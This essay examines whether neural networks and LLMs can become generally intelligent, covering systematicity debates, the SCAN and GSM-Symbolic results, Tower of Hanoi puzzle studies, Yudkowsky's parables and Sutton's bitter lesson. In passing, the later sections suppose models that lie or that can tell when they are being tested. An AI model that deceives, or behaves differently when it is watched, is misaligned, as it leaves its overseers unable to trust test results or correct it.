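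Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by saying that thoughts have parts. If the mind builds "John loves Mary" out of separate symbols for John, loving and Mary, anyone who has those symbols and the rule for combining them can also build "Mary loves John". They thought the networks of the time had nothing comparable. A researcher might label one unit "John loves Mary", but the label only helps the reader. The unit has no part that stands for John, and having it does not make the network any more likely to have a unit for "Mary loves John".

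The same goes for reasoning. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from the same sentence with four names, can also infer it from the sentence with three. A network could easily fail with three names, or draw the inference only from premises it had learned on a certain day of the week. If minds were networks, Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote, gaps in ability "should proliferate arbitrarily".

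Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated two replies. The first was that a builder could make sure that every network able to represent one of the two sentences could also represent the other. They answered that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it, and that the only known mechanism for producing it throughout a mind was symbolic. The second was that a network could run a symbolic system, much as the circuits of an ordinary computer run a program. They had no objection to that, but said the network would then be a theory of the mind's hardware, and the program would contain all the psychology.

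Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about human minds, and it does not by itself count against building an intelligent machine. Someone who wants to build general intelligence can accept that a network merely runs a symbolic system, because the machine would be just as intelligent either way. A critic therefore has to add that networks trained in the ordinary way will not become systematic. They gave reasons to suspect this, but they did not train any networks to test it.

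### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, answered that a network can represent structure without giving each part its own place. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, described the method, which he called the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of roles, such as the one who loves and the one who is loved, together with whatever fills them. Each role and each filler is a list of numbers, that is, a pattern of activity over many units. To bind a filler f to a role r, you multiply every number in f by every number in r. Then you add up all the bindings:

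$$s=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

A small example (leaving out the verb) shows how this works. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1). Then

$$\text{John loves Mary}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

"Mary loves John" gives a different grid, with 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and −1 in the bottom row. No single number in either grid stands for John, but the network can recover his pattern. To find who does the loving, it multiplies each row of the first grid by (1, 1), adds the products in each row and halves each sum. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together are John's pattern. Recovery is exact as long as no role's pattern is a combination of the others. If there are more roles than the network has room for, the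 answers gradually become less accurate.

So Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong if they thought that a pattern spread across a whole network could not have constituents. It is less clear whether such a network escapes their dilemma, since they could call it a symbolic system in disguise. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, rejected that description. He wanted networks to process these patterns in their usual way, by satisfying many loose constraints at once, and he thought that step-by-step symbol manipulation only approximates what such a network does. But he admitted that the learning methods of the time seemed too weak for a network to find such representations on its own. A person had to supply them, and a critic of learning machines could reasonably say that supplying them was the hard part.

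They also disagreed about whether a word contributes the same thing to every sentence. Smolensky thought that the representation of "coffee" would differ somewhat between coffee in a can and coffee on a tree. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this would leave reasoning unexplained. In their example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing throughout. Today's LLMs adjust the representation of each word to its context, as Smolensky thought would happen, and they still draw the conclusion about turtles.

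### What the philosophers left untested

The argument went on for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that a network might be systematic, but only by luck, because you could equally well train one to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". Several philosophers replied that you can also write a symbolic program with that gap, so both kinds of system need something further to make them systematic. David Chalmers added that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument proves too much, because it would apply to every neural network, including one that runs a symbolic system, and the brain is a neural network.

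These replies seem right to me as logic, and they leave the practical question where it was.

 Nobody had measured how systematic a trained network would be, or how systematic people are.

The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley made the first of these easier to measure by dividing it into grades. A network in the weakest grade can handle new sequences of familiar words. A strongly systematic network accepts "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in its training. A network in the top grade must also get the meaning right. Networks soon reached the weakest grade, but claims that they had gone further were disputed. Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder observed in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that it was generally unclear whether existing models met the 1988 challenge, and Hadley thought their own attempt was a borderline case at best.

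Phillips and Halford cited psychological data in which people generalised from structure alone, then simulated two widely used kinds of network. Neither kind generalised to the same degree as people, but networks built on tensor products did. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of the common networks of the time, and Smolensky's view of what a network could do if someone designed it for the purpose.

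### Learning to jump twice

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who both worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, published a test that anyone could run. It was called SCAN and consisted of about 20,000 commands in a tiny artificial language, each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over. The networks were recurrent ones, which read a command word by word while keeping a running memory. Lake and Baroni varied which commands the networks saw in training:

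| Commands in the test | Commands in training | Best network's score |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | The other four-fifths | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions | Those that need 22 or fewer | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | "Turn left" alone, and commands without it | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words | "Jump" alone, and commands without it | 1.2% |

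When training and test items were drawn from the same pool, as is conventional, the networks scored almost perfectly. But a network trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" could almost never carry out "jump twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted a very similar gap thirty years earlier. The networks probably did better on "turn left" because left turns also occur in the action sequences for many other commands, so training had included them in combination.

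Networks did not do as badly on every new command as they did on "jump". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a follow-up by João Loula, Baroni and Lake, also from 2018, in which networks correctly carried out "jump around right" without having seen the phrase in training. They still did very badly on commands longer or shorter than those they were trained on.

Lake and Baroni then looked for a training method that would fix the failure, and published the result in *Nature* in 2023. They first gave the problem to 25 people, who saw 14 examples in an invented language in which "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one, and "fep" meant doing the previous thing three times. The participants then interpreted new combinations, and 80.7 per cent of their answers followed the rules. Their mistakes followed patterns, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. People are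 thus fairly systematic at this task, though less so than the 1988 paper would lead you to expect.

The network was a transformer, the standard design behind LLMs, with no built-in symbols. Lake and Baroni trained it differently, on a long series of small invented languages in which the words had new meanings each time. Memorising what "dax" meant was useless, so the network had to learn how to work out meanings from a few examples and recombine them. It gave the rule-based answer 82.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading LLM of the day, scored between 14 and 58 per cent, depending on how the researchers presented the task. The network's mistakes also resembled people's, though this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included human-like mistakes in its training.

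Similar training fixed one failure of systematicity but not another. A network trained this way had an error rate under 1 per cent on SCAN's "jump" test, but it got every item wrong on the test of longer sequences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded a mechanism that makes networks systematic, and wrote that symbolic architecture was the only one anyone had proposed. Training on many changing languages is such a mechanism, at least for new combinations of words. A defender could say that the network learned to run a symbolic system internally, and the test scores can't rule this out. But that defence gives up the claim that matters to a builder, that ordinary networks would not become systematic by learning.

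A different method worked on the longer sequences. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had given an existing LLM 14 worked examples of splitting a command into shorter ones and translating those in turn. The model then got at least 99 per cent of SCAN right, including the long commands. When the examples showed only step-by-step reasoning, it got 16 per cent of the long commands right. SCAN had been public for years, so test items may have been in the model's training data, but recall alone would not explain why the kind of example made so much difference. However, the examples showed the model how to break the problem up, which people in the 2023 study had to work out for themselves.

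### Altered school mathematics

As LLMs improved, the dispute moved from invented languages to reasoning. A popular benchmark, GSM8K, contained about 8,500 school mathematics problems. These were public, so a high score might reflect memorization. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 of the problems and making 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. Someone who can solve a problem about 15 trees can usually solve the same problem about 18 trees, but most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. The researchers concluded that LLMs of the time lacked genuine logical reasoning.

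They also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Scores fell by up to 65 per cent on such problems.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison between the original problems and the versions with new names and numbers, using 20 of the same models, all with downloadable weights. Of the 20, 19 still did worse on the altered problems, but they argued that most of these drops were too small to distinguish from chance with only 100 original problems. A model that gets 80 of 100 problems right could easily have got 76 or 84 on another set of equal difficulty.

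To take account of this, they estimated the probability p of a right answer from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 v+u_q$$

where v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one, and u_q allows each of the 100 problems to have its own difficulty. If altering a problem does harm, β₁ is negative. They repeated the estimate 2,000 times for each model, each time drawing a fresh sample from the 100 problems, to see how much it depended on which problems happened to be included.

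The drop was statistically significant for eight models. But if you run 20 tests at the usual threshold, you should expect about one false positive even when there are no real differences. After a correction for this, only the drop for Microsoft's small phi-2, from 60 to 39.7 per cent, remained significant.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers, although the Apple researchers had written that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz's team allowed for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. When they asked one model, Phi-2, to write a short program for each problem, so that a computer did the sums, it scored 66.6 per cent on the altered problems, slightly better than its 63 per cent on the originals. Phi-2 could apparently work out which calculations were needed but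 was bad at doing them.

Other models failed for other reasons. Gemma-2b, a small Google model, coped with the altered problems once the worked examples listed the given quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. Meta's Llama-3-8B did badly with new formats. Its score on the original problems fell from 55 to 21 per cent when the researchers only reworded the worked examples, and it left many answers blank, so its failure is very little evidence about its mathematical ability. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only two models for which the researchers found no better explanation than the repetition of patterns from training data.

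This is a good correction to the original paper, but it doesn't show that the effect was absent. A drop that fails a significance test may still be real, and 19 drops out of 20 would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the models were independent. But the models all answered the same problems and several belong to the same families, so the larger numbers could have pushed all their scores in one direction. It is also not obvious that trouble with large numbers should be set aside as mere arithmetic. The rule for addition is the same for long numbers as for short ones, and applying a rule regardless of the input is much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity, though people also make more slips with long numbers. The re-evaluation also left out the problems with irrelevant remarks, where the drops had been largest.

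### Puzzles of growing size

In June 2025 a team at Apple that included Mirzadeh published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The team tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time, instead of school problems. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 and 10 need 1,023.

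The team tested reasoning models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and compared some of them with their non-reasoning counterparts. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Two other findings seemed more damaging. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter workings, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi also hardly helped. The study did not test people for comparison, and Marcus, who welcomed it, conceded that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs.

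The quickest reply came from Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy and listed Claude Opus as his co-author. Lawsen pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had tested such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that models had run out of space to list their moves, and that they did well when asked for a program that prints the solution. He later said that the piece had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

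The complaint about impossible puzzles is plainly correct, but the one about space is only partly correct. The models could write about 64,000 word fragments, which at roughly ten fragments per move is enough for 12 discs but not for 13. Scores had already collapsed by ten discs, when the models still had enough space.

A different explanation covers more of the collapse. The team counted a solution as correct only if every move was. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, and its errors are independent, it will complete a puzzle of n discs with probability

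$$0.999^{\,2^n-1}$$

which is 88 per cent for 7 discs, 36 per cent for 10 and less than 2 per cent for 12. A graph of these scores looks like a sudden loss of ability, though the model is exactly as reliable on every move as before. This doesn't account for the shorter workings, which remain the most interesting result in the paper.

A Spanish group led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela repeated two of the puzzles the following month. Once they removed the impossible cases, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. But models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them work through the puzzle a few moves at a time. The test had therefore caused only the river-crossing failure.

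In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used a small, cheap LLM with no special training in reasoning. Each call asked the model for one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led the others by enough votes. The researchers had put the strategy for choosing moves in the instructions, so the system had to execute a strategy reliably but not discover one. The Apple team had also supplied the procedure, but found that the models it tested could not execute it reliably.

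Whether this answers the Apple paper depends on whether you take the design to be the trained model alone or the whole system built around it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the model from the product, which may also include memory, other programs and rules for choosing among outputs, and recommends specifying these parts when describing a capability. An LLM may be unreliable when it lists a thousand moves in one go, even if a system that consults the same LLM a million times is reliable. A critic who says only that "LLMs can't reason" has not specified which of the two will fail.

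None of these scores describes the models of late 2026. The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic left out newer models and used only ones with fewer than 30 billion connection strengths, which was small even when Apple ran its tests. Current chatbots get the kiwi problem right. Models have also improved at longer reasoning. An earlier version of Claude had failed on ten discs, but by November 2026, seventeen months after *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the approach and a computer checked every step, so the proof doesn't show what the model can do unaided. It is still strong evidence that the 2025 collapse was not a limit on how long systems built on LLMs can sustain a chain of reasoning.

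## Whether building a mind requires a theory of minds

The companies that built today's LLMs did so without an agreed theory of how people think. In 2007 and 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this approach was hopeless. Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Unlike Dreyfus, he never doubted that a digital computer could think, but he thought nearly everyone trying to make one think was avoiding the real work of finding out what intelligence is.

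Dreyfus and Fodor said that a kind of machine lacked something. Yudkowsky changes the objection a little by saying that the builder lacks an explanation of how minds work. The necessity premise is then that nobody can build a mind without that explanation.

### People who can add but don't know how

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) is a parable about people who evolved the ability to count and add sheep but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators contain sums that experts have typed in, for numbers up to a hundred. Anyone who enters "two hundred plus two hundred" gets an error message. The experts expect it to take at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old, and everyone has a remedy:

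- type in more facts, until the calculator has common sense about numbers;
- build one that learns how numbers are related, as children do from sets of apples;
- build one that understands natural language, so that it can pick up sums from the Web;
- let arithmetic evolve, or emerge from a complex system;
- wait for computers as powerful as a brain;
- scan a brain and simulate the circuits that add;
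- train a neural network, and never find out how it adds.

Others in the parable say that the problem is beyond human understanding, or that a machine could only shuffle labels. Yudkowsky's complaint is that none of these people is looking for the missing insight, which is that numbers have parts. A table of every sum of two 32-digit binary numbers would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. A computer avoids the table by working along the digits from the right:

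$$s_i=a_i\oplus b_i\oplus c_i,\qquad c_{i+1}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if at least two of }a_i,b_i,c_i\text{ are }1\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here a and b are the digits to add, c is the carry, s is the digit of the answer, and ⊕ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The rule covers only eight cases, and the computer repeats the same step 32 times, so someone who knows the rule doesn't need a larger table.

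Yudkowsky's best real example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If your burglar alarm goes off, you suspect a burglar, but if you then hear of a small earthquake, you mostly stop suspecting one. Researchers had devised dozens of special logics to capture this sort of reasoning, and none was satisfactory. Probability handles it easily. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in a thousand, independently, and that either one always sets off the alarm. Once the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is about one in two. Once you know about the earthquake, the chance goes back to one in a thousand. Pearl's methods made such calculations practical for large networks of causes, and the special logics became unnecessary.

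Yudkowsky drew a very strong conclusion from cases like this: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." One reader replied that someone who shoots at random is still more likely to hit the target than someone who doesn't shoot.

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied the complaint to AI, arguing that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly. He listed five proposals he kept hearing: running the best available neural network algorithms on a computer as fast as the brain, waiting for the Internet to become intelligent, typing in enormous numbers of common-sense facts, duplicating a brain part by part, and evolving an AI. He described the first three as ways of hitting the problem "with a really big rock". He conceded that the last two would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

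### LLMs as a test of the parable

Developers of LLMs combined several of the ridiculed remedies. They trained neural networks on text from the Web, with vastly more computing power than anyone had in 2007, and the networks learned relations among words and things that nobody had typed in. The developers did not know how the trained networks would work internally. These networks can now write software, translate text and prove theorems.

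In 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not thought stacking more layers of transformers would lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already taken the approach further than he expected. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers defend the old essays anyway, saying that he was attacking a bad inference from "this program resembles the brain in one respect" to "this program will be intelligent". It was a bad inference, and nobody could have produced GPT-4 in 2008 by making the networks of that year wider. Defenders also say that the essays were about explanation, since a network that can add explains addition no better than a person who can add. That is true too, but he had also made a claim about what would work. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said that he didn't think you could solve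 AI by throwing people or computers at it, and that it needed good methods and well-chosen researchers. He had never declared the neural network route impossible, but a student who asked him in 2008 whether to pursue it would have got a fairly clear no.

The comparison with addition was misleading because arithmetic has a short rule, and learning to read is a roundabout way to find it. Language is either part of general intelligence or a record of a great deal of it, so learning from text is a much more direct route to intelligence than to arithmetic. Yudkowsky seems to have expected intelligence to have a compact core from which language would follow. If it did, you might expect someone to build that core before building a machine that talks fluently. The fluent machine came first, which is some evidence against a compact core, but a short theory might exist that nobody has found.

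Researchers have even run a version of the parable. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition "modulo 113", which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. There are 12,769 possible sums. The network saw 30 per cent of them, memorised those, and much later in training began to get the others right as well. Nanda's team then took the network apart. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and to add the angles, using the school identity

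$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

Nobody had suggested this method to the network, so training can find a real rule for addition that the builders did not supply, and they can discover the rule afterwards. However, the network could only handle the 113 numbers it was built for, whereas a person who understands addition can use the digit-by-digit rule to add numbers of any length.

Hanson made a different mistake, about how AI systems would acquire human knowledge. He wrote in 2008 that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, because complex systems also need a lot of good content. He thought builders would have to find a way to inherit large parts of what humans had already worked out. His demand for content looks very good in hindsight, but he expected AI projects to accumulate it by sharing standards and databases.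 Developers instead got it by training their networks on text that people had written for one another.

### What the understanding is for

The 2008 essay opens with a conversation Yudkowsky recalled with a man who had no technical background and wanted to build an AI without understanding how it worked. Yudkowsky replied that even if this succeeded, you could not predict that the outcome would be good. This claim is separate from whether the approach would work, and LLMs have not refuted it. He developed it further in a book chapter published that year, warning that neural networks were opaque and that people might end up with powerful techniques that could not be made safe. He now relies on this claim almost entirely. In a podcast discussion that Aaronson transcribed, he said that AIs are "grown more than built".

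Growing a network also takes knowledge, but it is knowledge of the training procedure. For an LLM, developers choose a measure of error, usually

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where x₁ to x_T are the successive words or word fragments of a text, θ stands for all the connection strengths, and p is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. The error is large when the network is often surprised. The procedure then changes each connection strength slightly in the direction that reduces L. Every line of this is clear to the people who wrote it, and none of it tells them what the network will have learned.

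They can forecast L itself quite well. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of connection strengths and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. For a model with 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion fragments, the formula gives about 1.94, and doubling both lowers it to about 1.89. A developer can therefore decide whether a larger model is worth the money without a theory of language. But the formula does not predict whether the larger model will be able to solve a given kind of puzzle, or whether it will lie.

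*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts LLMs with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. IBM's engineers could have said what every number in Deep Blue meant and roughly what would happen if they changed it. Nobody can do this for an LLM. The best counterexample Yudkowsky had seen by the end of 2024 came from Transluce, a research laboratory. Many LLMs at the time mistakenly rated 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers found that when a small Llama model made this mistake, parts of it associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses became active. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that a programmer could have fixed the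 same bug in a five-line program without any research.

People sometimes control things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but John Vane worked out its main mechanism only in 1971. They could rely on it because they had given it to many patients, in doses and circumstances that did not change much. The aspirin example is a decent reply to the objection when an AI keeps behaving as it did in tests. It is weaker when a system is more capable than anything its developers have tested, or can tell when they are testing it. A reader of *Artificial Addition* compared AGI to William Tell's target, where a near miss could be very unfortunate.

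Yudkowsky and Soares still think such an understanding is possible. Their supplement *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that the brains that chipped handaxes went on to design nuclear reactors, so there must be some general pattern that both jobs use. They also point out that people once thought chemistry could never explain life. These are reasons to expect a pattern, but it could still be too complicated to help anyone. They accept that an LLM in particular may have no short explanation, since the same behaviour might come from a thousand places in the network.

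### Evolution, steam engines and aeroplanes

Natural selection produced human minds without understanding anything. This refutes the strict claim that building a mind requires a theory of minds, and Yudkowsky never disputed it. The difficulty is that selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and each trial provides very little information, roughly whether an animal left more offspring than its neighbours.

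Training a neural network is similarly blind but much less wasteful. After each batch of examples, a model with a billion connections gets a separately calculated correction for each one, using a few times the computation needed to run the model once. Yudkowsky's list had included evolution, which needs no insight but an enormous amount of computation, and he had recommended insight instead. Training by calculated corrections lies between the two. Researchers had used it since the 1980s, so he knew about it, but like most people, he did not expect it to achieve so much.

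Evolution also provides some evidence about whether there is a simple theory of intelligence to find. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) collected it for Yudkowsky's institute in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*. Brain size correlates with intelligence within humans, within rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could increase intelligence by adding more of the same tissue. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which would be surprising if it took a long series of lucky tricks. But people are very good at seeing and finding their way and poor at long mental arithmetic, which looks more like a collection of special abilities that we reuse for other jobs. There is also a selection effect, because even if nervous systems almost never evolve, any creature that can wonder about it lives on a planet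 where they did. They concluded that the evidence weakly favoured simple principles.

They also set out what each answer would lead us to expect:

| | If simple principles explain intelligence | If it is a collection of special tricks | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI advances | A conceptual breakthrough, with little warning | Gradually, through more hardware or more tricks | Mostly through more computing power and data, with a few general inventions such as the transformer |
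| Whether builders understand the result | Perhaps well enough to show that it is safe | No, it is a black box | It is largely a black box |
| What builders take from the brain | The principle that makes it work | Useful tricks, copied without the principle | A few general ideas, and little detail |

The history of AI doesn't fit either answer to this question well. I suspect people used "intelligence" to mean two things: the method of learning, which turned out to be short and general, and what a system ends up knowing, which is enormous and untidy.

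Engineers have often built machines before anyone had a general theory of how they worked. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved its efficiency in the 1760s. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's, and he still thought of heat as a kind of fluid. Engineers arrived at the theory by studying the engine. But Newcomen and Watt did have some physics to work with. Newcomen's engine depended on atmospheric pressure, which scientists had investigated in the previous century, and Watt measured how much heat steam carries.

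Flight is the example that Yudkowsky chose, and it only half supports him. The Montgolfier brothers sent people up in a balloon in 1783 believing that smoke had a special power to lift, when the lift came from hot air. A wrong theory was good enough for a balloon. An aeroplane required more. Wilbur and Orville Wright calculated the lift of their early gliders from a formula then in general use,

$$\text{lift}=k\,S\,V^2\,C$$

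where S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k was a constant that engineers had taken to be 0.005 since the eighteenth century. The gliders lifted much less than they should have. From their own measurements the brothers concluded that k was about 0.0033, which by itself removes a third of the calculated lift. In late 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings to find better values of C. They flew in 1903. The mathematics that explains why a wing produces lift mostly appeared between 1902 and 1918, and they did not use it.

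The Wrights therefore had the concept Yudkowsky asked for, one of lift that did not depend on birds, but they had no theory of where lift comes from. Like Hoffmann's team, they had a formula with measured numbers in it. The important difference is that the Wrights could also say what their machine was supposed to do. It had to produce lift, a force you can measure with a balance. A language model's error is just as easy to measure, but nobody has shown that lower error is the same thing as greater intelligence.

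### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by reward), went further than the engineers' examples and argued that building in a theory of the mind usually does harm. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI and found a recurring sequence. Researchers put their own understanding into a program, which helps at once and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, and a method that simply makes better use of growing computing power overtakes the program.

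Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. In Go, twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play made earlier efforts to encode human knowledge of the game irrelevant. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features have replaced programs that looked for edges or cylinders. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that we should build in only the methods for discovering them.

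Sutton and Yudkowsky both think that typing human knowledge into a machine is a mistake, but this is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky advises doing instead. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake because the machine could not generate the knowledge itself, and Sutton says much the same when he asks for agents that can discover as we do.

Sutton's history is somewhat tidier than the events. Deep Blue's search was massive, but its designers also gave it about 8,000 features for judging a position, and a grandmaster helped to adjust them. Modern vision networks, as he says himself, have the notion of convolution built in, which means applying the same small detector all over the image. That idea came partly from experiments on the visual cortex of cats. His own field owes something to psychology too. One of its basic rules, which he developed in the 1980s, adjusts the estimated value V of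 a situation s after each step:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the speed of learning. The part in brackets is the surprise, or how much better things look now than the learner expected. Sutton took this partly from theories of how animals learn to associate a bell with food, and in the 1990s neuroscientists found cells in monkeys' brains whose activity resembles it. So a theory of natural intelligence can help a builder, though in these cases the theories that helped were about how brains learn or process signals in general, and the ones that failed were about what people know.

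It is unclear whether LLMs support Sutton's lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that they use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Growth in computing power may also slow. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* (2026) asks how useful the lesson will be if we are near a limit to what scaling can do, or to how much further we can physically scale. It cites the economist Joshua Gans, whose model describes AI that does very well on one request and fails confidently on another that looks almost the same. Sutton's lesson is about which of two approaches does better as computing gets cheaper, so it doesn't guarantee that the better one will reach general intelligence.

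### Three projects that began with the mind or the brain

Yudkowsky tried to follow his own advice in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which divided the mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. No working AI came of it. He wrote the paper for a collection edited by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who did far more to turn such theories into software.

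Goertzel thinks a mind needs several different kinds of reasoning that help one another when one gets stuck. He calls this cognitive synergy. His company Webmind pursued an early version in the late 1990s and collapsed in 2001. Parts of the software from its successor, Novamente, became OpenCog in 2008, an open-source project that Yudkowsky's institute supported. The institute also made Goertzel its director of research. OpenCog keeps its knowledge in one large network of linked symbols. One program draws uncertain conclusions from it, another evolves small programs to solve problems, and a third allocates attention. In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk arguing that machines could surpass us within ten years "if we really, really try", by which he meant with proper funding. In 2017 his company SingularityNET raised 36 million dollars in about a minute by selling digital tokens, though much of its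 business was a marketplace for other people's AI. He has since been rebuilding OpenCog under the name Hyperon.

Critics of such designs doubt that the parts do what their names suggest, such as whether a part labelled "concept formation" can form concepts. Yudkowsky complained in 2008, without naming Goertzel, about AI designs that consist of boxes with impressive labels and arrows between them. Goertzel can answer that if intelligence depends on synergy between the parts, a system with half of them will perform much less than half as well, so he would expect poor results along the way. This makes his theory hard to test, because poor results would also be expected if it were wrong. His software has controlled virtual pets, analysed genetic data and handled some of the conversation of the robot Sophia, but after more than 25 years, none of it has shown anything like the range of an LLM.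 In 2023 Goertzel directed the objection at his rivals, arguing that LLMs would not become AGI by themselves because their reasoning and originality were too limited.

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, based his approach to AI on the brain. The neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, looks much the same everywhere, whether it handles sight, touch or language. Hawkins inferred that all of it runs one general procedure, which mainly learns sequences and predicts what will come next. He published this theory in 2004 and founded Numenta in 2005 to develop it and build machines based on it. In his later version of the theory, the neocortex consists of thousands of small columns. Each column learns complete models of objects by tracking where its sensor is on them, and the columns vote on what they are sensing.

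In 2014 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that Hawkins had the right intuitions, but that he and his colleagues had greatly underestimated how hard it was to make the ideas work and had not come close to the best results on any serious task. LeCun has since founded a company based on his own idea of what minds need. Also in 2014, Marcus and two co-authors questioned the biology. They argued that the cortex probably uses many different elementary operations, in which case a search for a single one would fail. The two criticisms are separate, because Hawkins could be right about the cortex and still be unable to build anything with his theory.

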